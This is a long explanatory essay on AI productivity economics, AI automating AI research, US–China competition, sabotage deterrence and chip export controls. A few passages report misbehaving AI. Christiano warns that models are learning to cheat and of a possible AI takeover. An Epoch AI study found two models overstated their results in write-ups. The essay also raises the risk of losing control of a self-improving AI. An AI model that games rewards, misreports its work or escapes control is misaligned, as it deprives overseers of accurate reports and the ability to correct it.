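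For the share, he started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues found language models could speed up. Weighted by wages, these make up 19.9 per cent of work. He then assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23 per cent of that work within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. This leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. For the saving, he averaged the results of early experiments on customer service and professional writing, which gave 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the saving in total costs was 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent over a decade. He reduced this to about 0.53 per cent because the experiments had used tasks that were easy to learn.

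The formula is simple enough to try with other numbers. The first row below is Acemoglu's, and the others are illustrations.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving on labour | Total cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 19.9% | 27% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 80% | 43% | 17% |

The second row assumes that AI becomes worth using for every task Acemoglu counted as exposed. In the last row, AI adds about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth, enough to more than double the American average of the past decade.

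Both of Acemoglu's main inputs now look too low. The 27 per cent came from people using the chatbots of 2023, and an agent that finishes a project by itself saves nearly all of the labour except the checking. If the St. Louis estimate is right, by August 2025 AI had already raised output per hour by about as much as he expected it to raise national income in ten years, around 1 per cent.

The last row still requires firms to hand over 40 per cent of all tasks to AI, which would take much more than better models. In 2025, workers were using AI in under 6 per cent of their hours. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which Acemoglu knew could matter a great deal. His number is out of date, but his method remains useful because an optimist who applies it has to specify which tasks will change and how much each will save.

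### Late gains, bottlenecks and rapid growth

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a technology like AI takes time to raise productivity, as electric motors did in factories, and that productivity statistics will miss the early gains. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain its staff, clean up its data and redesign its procedures. Statisticians count the hours this takes but do not count the result as output.

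Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a day, and it assigns five of them to reorganise the business. Output falls to 95 units while the firm still employs 100 people, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. When the five return to their usual work, the reorganised firm makes 110 units a day. Measured productivity rises by almost 16 per cent from its low point, although it is only 10 per cent higher than at the start. When the three economists counted this kind of hidden investment in computers and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. The effect makes a gradual improvement look like a slump followed by a jump. Believers in any technology can also use it to excuse poor results, as they could with David's argument about the dynamo.

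Bottlenecks could limit the gains even after firms have reorganised. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth is limited by work that is essential but hard to improve, however good people or machines become at everything else. If developing a drug takes four years in the laboratory and six years of trials, AI that does the laboratory work overnight cuts the total from ten years to six.

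The same calculation applies to a whole economy if people move to the tasks AI cannot do and every task remains necessary. When AI does a share *a* of the work at *k* times human speed, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*).

| Share of work AI does | Output if AI is 10 times as fast | Output if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
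| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Automating half of all work, even perfectly, only doubles output. Over twenty years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, which is large but not explosive. Automating the last few tasks raises output far more than automating the first few. If AI is fast enough, automating 90 per cent of work multiplies output by ten, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten again. Steady progress in automation could therefore bring modest growth for years and then a very sharp acceleration, so a long period of disappointing growth statistics would not rule out that acceleration.

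In their argument for explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu consider the far end of this table, where AI can replace human labour broadly, and ask whether the world economy could then grow about ten times as fast as it does now. If the computers needed to do one person's job cost $100,000 and produce $50,000 a year after running costs, and the owners reinvest half of that $50,000, the number of AI workers grows by 25 per cent a year. The human population grows by less than 1 per cent a year. If computers became cheaper, the number of AI workers would grow even faster.

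They examined nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The bottleneck argument is the most serious objection, because even a small share of work that only people can do would eventually hold everything else back, though how soon depends on the size of that share.

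Workers might not share in the growth. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep rising while enough tasks still require people, because workers are scarce and machines make them more productive. If AI takes over every task, wages can collapse even as output grows rapidly.

### "Normal technology" and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, gave the case for slow change its best-known name in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, but they reject treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

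Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting those products, and expect each to move at its own speed. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but when independent researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Better models would not remove the need for such checks, so they expect the economic effects to take decades.

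In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced a new research organisation and placed it on a chart that shows how seriously people take AI's potential on one axis and the obstacles to its effects on the other. They think many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions take only the obstacles seriously. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects.

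They accept that clinical trials are the bottleneck in drug development, but ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by doing more of the testing on computers. On this view, the delay is partly a choice, which is more hopeful than what the bottleneck models suggest. They also see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The contrast between METR's results and Epoch AI's office tasks fits this well. The Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because nobody can check a logo or an animation automatically, yet AI's score on such projects has risen more than sixteenfold.

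In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is true. Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a better objection in 2025. They pointed out that individuals don't wait for their institutions, and that many doctors and lawyers were using chatbots at work before their employers had a policy on it.

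The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued against the idea of slow adoption more directly in late 2025. He noted that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee takes months to become useful and the hire may turn out to be a mistake. An AI as capable as a person could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. Patel concluded that such an AI would spread very fast, and that slow adoption mostly shows that models still lack abilities employees have. If he is right, the delay will end when the models improve, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much of it to remain.

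Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project agreed in November 2025 that AI would be a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They still disagree about whether that is likely, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI can take over AI research.

Adoption also varies more between kinds of work than either side's general argument suggests. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has to test it, train its doctors and decide who is liable for errors, while someone who needs a logo can buy one from an AI agent without reorganising anything. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that within months of ChatGPT's release, freelancers on Upwork in the most affected occupations were getting about 2 per cent fewer jobs and earning about 5 per cent less each month, although the models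 of that time could complete almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

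## AI that does AI research: the proposed finish line

AI companies avoid most of the delays that slow adoption elsewhere. They build the agents, employ the people who use them and can change their procedures within days. Unlike a new version of Maven, which does not design the next version, a new language model can start writing the code and running the experiments for its successor almost immediately.

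In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design better machines. He thought the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This is the main argument that a long run of gradual gains could end in a sudden jump. It explains why Toner treated recursive self-improvement as the only serious candidate for a finish line in a race with China.

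### When the loop speeds up

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, divides the loop into three stages: better models do more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models.

AI already helps to improve AI whenever a programmer at an AI company uses it. This loop accelerates only if each gain speeds up research by more than it increases the research needed for the next gain. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research a company can do each month with the same staff and chips, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If the second needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, it takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, but if it needs 2.5 times as much, it takes 15 months.

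| Doubling | Each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | Twice as much | 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6.8 | 12 | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 12 | 23.4 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 12 | 29.3 |
| All five | 37 | 60 | 98 |

If the first column continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. Something would have to stop it, and the practical question is how capable AI would be by then. In the last column, AI doubles the company's research capacity at every step, yet progress still dwindles. So AI could speed up research a great deal without causing an explosion.

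Computing power is the most obvious limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If labour and computing matter equally, doubling the labour on a fixed number of chips multiplies research output by only the square root of two, a rise of 41 per cent. The second doubling in the first column then takes 12.7 months instead of nine, and the loop slows down, with each later doubling taking about 6 per cent longer than the one before.

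Experiments also take time. According to a forum comment by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. An AI that plans such a run in an afternoon still has to wait for it to finish. Small experiments are quicker, but Davidson notes that some methods may work only at large scale.

The third possible brake is research judgement, or knowing which experiments are worth running. An agent that runs ten times as many experiments but chooses them badly mainly uses up computing time. Good judgement loosens the other two brakes, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments has in effect doubled the supply of computing.

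### What agents do inside the companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own research. It estimated how often agents working without help finished the tasks its researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

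Doubling the success rate can more than double the benefit. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour explaining and checking a task that would take three hours to do by hand. Delegating it saves an average of 11 minutes if the AI succeeds 23 per cent of the time, and 53 minutes if it succeeds 46 per cent of the time.

OpenAI acknowledged that the researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the rise. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

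Other figures mostly measure activity. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher a little more than twice as productive, a large gain but much less than eightfold.

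The most suggestive evidence is about where research ideas come from. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff attributed the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the same staff complained about the agents' judgement. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

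### Whether progress has sped up

All this activity matters only if models are improving faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal test results, staffing and computing. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

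Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist has a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and long before agents could do much research. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger suggests that this second speedup may simply be the same training method reaching Anthropic later. Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

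Both explanations fit a single doubling of speed. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its pace should level off at the new rate in 2027, but if AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the agents improve.

Davidson moved moderately towards expecting an explosion after reading METR's assessment. The pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in computing, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps. He finds a milder view more plausible, that computing will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and the doubling does not test that view. He still calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

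The most dramatic figures come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards loss as the key to understanding progress in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits a trend to 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

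AI need not have caused this apparent discontinuity. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model OpenAI trained around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Human research that produced results late, followed by a quick increase in scale, would produce the same bend in the curve.

Loss also misses part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the company's loss curve and points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI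 Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The old loss trend therefore made progress in 2024 and 2025 look slower than it was, which exaggerates the contrast with 2026.

Broader capability indices show no matching break this year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Overall, the evidence supports an around twofold speed-up much better than a sevenfold one.

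### Two tests of research judgement

Two studies from October 2026 tested the third brake directly and seem to disagree.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent did the programming every time. This design separates judgement from coding skill. The study compared the model with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

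Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set a harder problem. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the problem.

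The results are compatible if AI is better at investigating a question than at finding the idea that makes a large difference. They also come from different models. A company needs both abilities, and one very good idea may be worth more than hundreds of efficient experiments. But AI can speed up its work without having the best ideas. If people supply the ideas and agents test each one with less than half the computing, as *TasteVal* suggests might be possible, the company can test more than twice as many on the chips it has.

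The Epoch result matters more for the table above. If people must supply the central ideas, the loop can still double the speed of research, as METR's estimate suggests it may have done, but it will then be limited by how many good ideas people have.

### How soon people expect a takeoff

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade, partly because they are predicting different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that extending METR's trend could put full self-improvement less than a year away, though he lists several ways this could be wrong. A simple model Kwa built in February put 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032.

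In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A year earlier, he had argued that models still lacked abilities employees have. AI's sudden success in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Mathematics is a more favourable case than AI research, though, because a computer can check a proof without waiting months for a training run.

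Ege Erdil, who helped make the case for explosive growth, is more cautious about when it might come. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores even when they haven't helped anyone, and that models are learning to cheat.

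Toner told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that she felt much less certain than people who expected superintelligence before the end of the decade, but she thought very advanced AI was likely enough to deserve a great deal of preparation. The later forecasts support that position, since even Erdil's 20 per cent is far too high for a government to ignore.

### From faster research to national power

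A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. To gain one, a country that automated AI research first would also have to keep its lead for long enough, prevent others from copying its advances, and turn the lead into military force or wealth.

America's current lead over China is short, and Toner's estimates of it shrank between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI compared when each country's models reached the same level of general capability and found that China had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. AISI found a similar gap for hacking. These comparisons use released models, so unreleased American models could make the true gap larger.

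A seven-month lead is a bigger advantage when progress is faster. When time horizons doubled every seven months, it amounted to one doubling. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it amounts to nearly two, so the leader's models can handle tasks almost four times as long as its rival's can. If self-improvement made the leader's research ten times as fast as it is today, the leader would make almost six years' worth of progress at today's pace in the seven months before its rival reached the same starting point.

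AI that does AI research is the best argument for a finish line, but it depends on AI continuing to speed up its own improvement. If research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, the leader slows down first, and the rival catches up because the problems it has left to solve are easier. Toner mostly doubts that the acceleration will continue, because she thinks AI may stay jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years, several times longer than any recent American lead in AI, and still did not gain control over the Soviet Union.

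Theft could end the lead much sooner, as Toner has pointed out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examined ways of stealing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. A rival with a stolen copy could start the loop from the same point, but would still need enough chips to run many copies and test the results.

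Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on its answers. This works only on a model the public can use, so a company that expected self-improvement to take off would have a strong reason to keep its best model to itself.

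Ideas may be harder to protect than models. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs in a public report could help a competitor, so could an employee who changed jobs or a spy who read the unredacted version.

Even a secret and lasting lead in AI would still have to be turned into military power or wealth. That could happen fastest in areas such as hacking or codebreaking, where the product is itself software. An army also needs factories, ammunition, trained soldiers and weapons that work in the field, and Maven's users ran into shortages outside the software almost at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival also apply here. Turning the lead into wealth would take even longer if AI sped up laboratory work but not trials and construction.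 An AI that could run factories and design robots would shorten these delays, so this argument is weaker over ten years than over one.

The leading country would also have to control the AI it had built. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. If Christiano is right, the first country to cross the finish line could lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have won.

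Toner complained to 80,000 Hours that officials also keep changing what they mean by winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined it as having the larger share of the chip market. A country could win by that definition without leading in AI self-improvement, and could lose even if its companies were automating AI research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a rival believed that self-improvement would bring a decisive advantage, it might act before knowing whether that was true. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) based a theory of deterrence on this fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

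Under this theory, a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI sabotages the project before it succeeds. It might begin with spying, then secretly damage a training run, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none tries to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position. They want governments to make the situation more stable by telling one another how they would respond to particular actions, and by building large data centres away from cities.

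The theory has an advantage over nuclear deterrence. A state can damage a training run without killing anyone, so a threat to do so is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city. Data centres that use as much power as a large town are also hard to hide.

Toner replies that sabotage lacks the clarity of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, and both sides know roughly what would follow, but nobody knows which improvement in AI would count as a bid for dominance. METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to tell. After 11 weeks with interviews and private data, its researchers were still very uncertain how to interpret much of what they had seen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but, in disagreement with the company, finds it plausible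 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with worse information, and might bomb a data centre if it judged wrongly.

The effect of sabotage is also uncertain. Unlike a destroyed city, a damaged training run can be restarted, and the company may have copies of its model elsewhere. OpenAI provided a small example of how work can shift in August, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The share of chips running those experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. If an attacker stopped one project, the company might similarly move the chips to another.

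More openness would help with the first problem. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how far they have automated their own research. Such figures could reassure a rival that no takeoff was under way, but if they showed that one was, the rival would learn that it had only a few months left to act.

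## Export controls and compute limits: laws that have to draw a line

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI, or control how fast its own companies develop it, needs a law with a boundary that a customs officer or a company's lawyer can identify, such as a number, a list or a date. If AI improves gradually, there may be no natural point at which to set that boundary.

Toner was partly warning about this problem in 2019 when she advised the US-China Commission that AI is not a "widget" to lock inside the country. She did not oppose every control, and told Wiblin and Harris that export rules probably already covered particular programs with military uses.

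The United States did restrict the export of encryption software that people abroad already used, as Wiblin tentatively recalled. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so Netscape offered a browser with weaker encryption abroad than at home. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used 250 idle workstations to find the correct one in three and a half hours. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and the government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

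### Chips and the machines that make them

In the year of Toner's warning, CSET was studying which ingredients of AI a government could control. Toner explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours in 2025, saying that before a government refuses to sell something, it should ask what the buyer will do instead. A country that can't buy American light bulbs will buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and it takes several jumbo jets to carry each machine. A few companies, most of them American, sell the software that engineers use to design chips.

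Even if AI is not a discrete product, the lithography machines used to make advanced chips are. Nobody can download one, and a rival that wants its own has to reproduce a supply chain that took decades to build. Chips are harder to control because they are small enough to smuggle, but a company needs thousands of them to train a large model, and very few factories can make the best ones. Software is the hardest of the three to control because it is easy to copy.

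Toner thinks the case for controlling chipmaking machines is straightforward, because these controls keep China dependent on American chips without much immediate harm to its economy. She sees more trade-offs in controlling chips, and regrets that the argument over them has drawn attention away from the machines, for which officials kept granting export licences. She still supports both kinds of control. In May 2025 she told lawmakers that access to advanced chips was America's "biggest advantage" over China in AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025).

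The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted both in October 2022. For chips it used a score called total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992. The limit was 4,800 and applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

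| Nvidia chip | Score | How the rules treated sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | An A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second; no licence required until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Designed to fit under a new limit of 2,400; no licence required until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Eligible for case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

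Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to comply with the export rules. In 2023, BIS responded to the A800 by dropping its test of connection speed and adding a measure of performance relative to chip size. The H20 calculated much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips of the time, but it had faster memory than the company's leading H100. Running a finished model depends heavily on fast memory, so the rules restricted training models more than running them.

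The latest limit for China seems to follow the products on sale. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended BIS's presumption that it would refuse licences for chips with scores below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, just under a limit that doesn't correspond to any change in AI. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and a seller can send China at most half as many of a product as it has shipped to American customers.

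### From the chip to the customer

Until 2023, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could have a foreign subsidiary buy it. BIS then began requiring a licence for such sales wherever the subsidiary was located, and BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that the requirement still applied.

Chinese companies could rent computing power more easily than they could import chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

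A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) said it was meant to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on shipping. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is a combined score of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Many American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

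The rule adds up the computing in data centres that work together as one system. This suits training, which needs chips that exchange data constantly. But a company can run separate copies of a finished model in unconnected data centres that are each below the limit. Ten such data centres could run ten times as many copies of a hacking agent as one, and each copy would work just as well.

With each revision, BIS has had to look beyond the chip, first to the company that owns it and then to the company that rents it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres and exporters now have to find out who owns their customers. Toner said in 2019 that the important questions about AI were who uses it and for what. Those questions are now part of the law on chips, and answering them is much harder than counting chips.

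### Three aims for one policy

Toner complained to 80,000 Hours that American officials kept changing their account of what the controls were for. Each aim they gave fits a different idea of what AI is. Officials first emphasised China's military and human rights abuses, then its ability to build very advanced AI. Later David Sacks described winning as having a larger share of the chip market.

| Aim | What AI would have to be | What selling H200s to a Chinese company would mean |
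|---|---|---|
| Weaken China's military | An important component of weapons and intelligence systems | A setback if the armed forces can use them |
| Slow China's work on advanced AI | A capability that gives whoever leads in it a large advantage | A setback, even if the buyer is a civilian company |
| Win market share | A product that spreads through the world economy | A success |

Toner thinks controls on data-centre chips make most sense as a way to slow advanced AI. A drone or missile carries a much smaller chip, and recognising faces or voices does not take a huge cluster either. Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports her point about drones, since the computers on the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars. Her argument is weaker for planning and intelligence, where armies increasingly use large language models.

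The official record also doesn't fully match her sequence. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that the 2022 controls were meant to stop foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI, so the controls combined military and AI aims from the start. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still emphasised China's military modernisation. Since Toner spoke, the government has partly returned to slowing advanced AI. BIS wrote that November's rule would hinder companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models, whether or not those companies work for an army.

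The US government therefore has one policy for selling H200s to China and another for stopping Chinese companies from renting similar chips in Malaysia. One possible defense of this combination is that China should get enough chips to stay a customer but not enough to catch up. That aim makes sense only if the advantage from computing power grows gradually. If a modest amount of extra computing power could start a runaway loop of AI self-improvement, licensing any H200s would be reckless. If AI spreads like electricity and nobody stays ahead for long, the controls mostly cost American companies sales and give China another reason to build its own chip industry, which it had already wanted since at least 2015.

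### Ten to the power of 25

Chip controls limit who can get computing power. Other laws use the amount of computing that went into a model to decide whether it deserves attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). A cluster of 2,900 H200 chips running at 40 per cent of top speed would reach that threshold in about 100 days.

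A developer that crosses the limit must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that neglect them.

American rules have used a limit ten times as high. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A week before the revocation, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a limit of 10^26. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and November's rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.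 A California law in force since January 2026 uses the same limit and requires developers of models above it to report serious safety incidents.

The control on weights had two large exceptions. It did not cover models whose weights anyone could already download, and it let people anywhere use a closed model over the internet. Both exceptions were sensible, since nobody can recall a public file and American companies wanted foreign customers. But they meant the rule governed where copies of a model were kept more than who could use it.

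### How a model gets under the limit

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. The true figure could be between five and 14 months.

OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3 show what this does to a fixed limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is twice the European limit. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each piece of text and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece, so the total was

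6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

V3 therefore needed about a sixth of GPT-4's computing, well under the limit, yet it did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. It was released twenty-one months after GPT-4. If the computing needed halves every eight months, it falls to about a sixth in that time, so V3 was in line with that rate.

A user can also make up for a smaller model by running it for longer. Suppose a large model solves a type of programming problem 80 per cent of the time, and a small one only 10 per cent. If a computer can check the answers and the small model's attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 per cent. That is about the large model's success rate in a single attempt, and limits on training don't cover the extra computing used to reach it. This works best where answers are easy to check,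 as they are in hacking. AISI found that models went further in simulated attacks when testers gave them more computing, which is consistent with this.

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, identifies several techniques that could cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much compute each time the model is run. That reduction is as large as the gap between the European and American limits.

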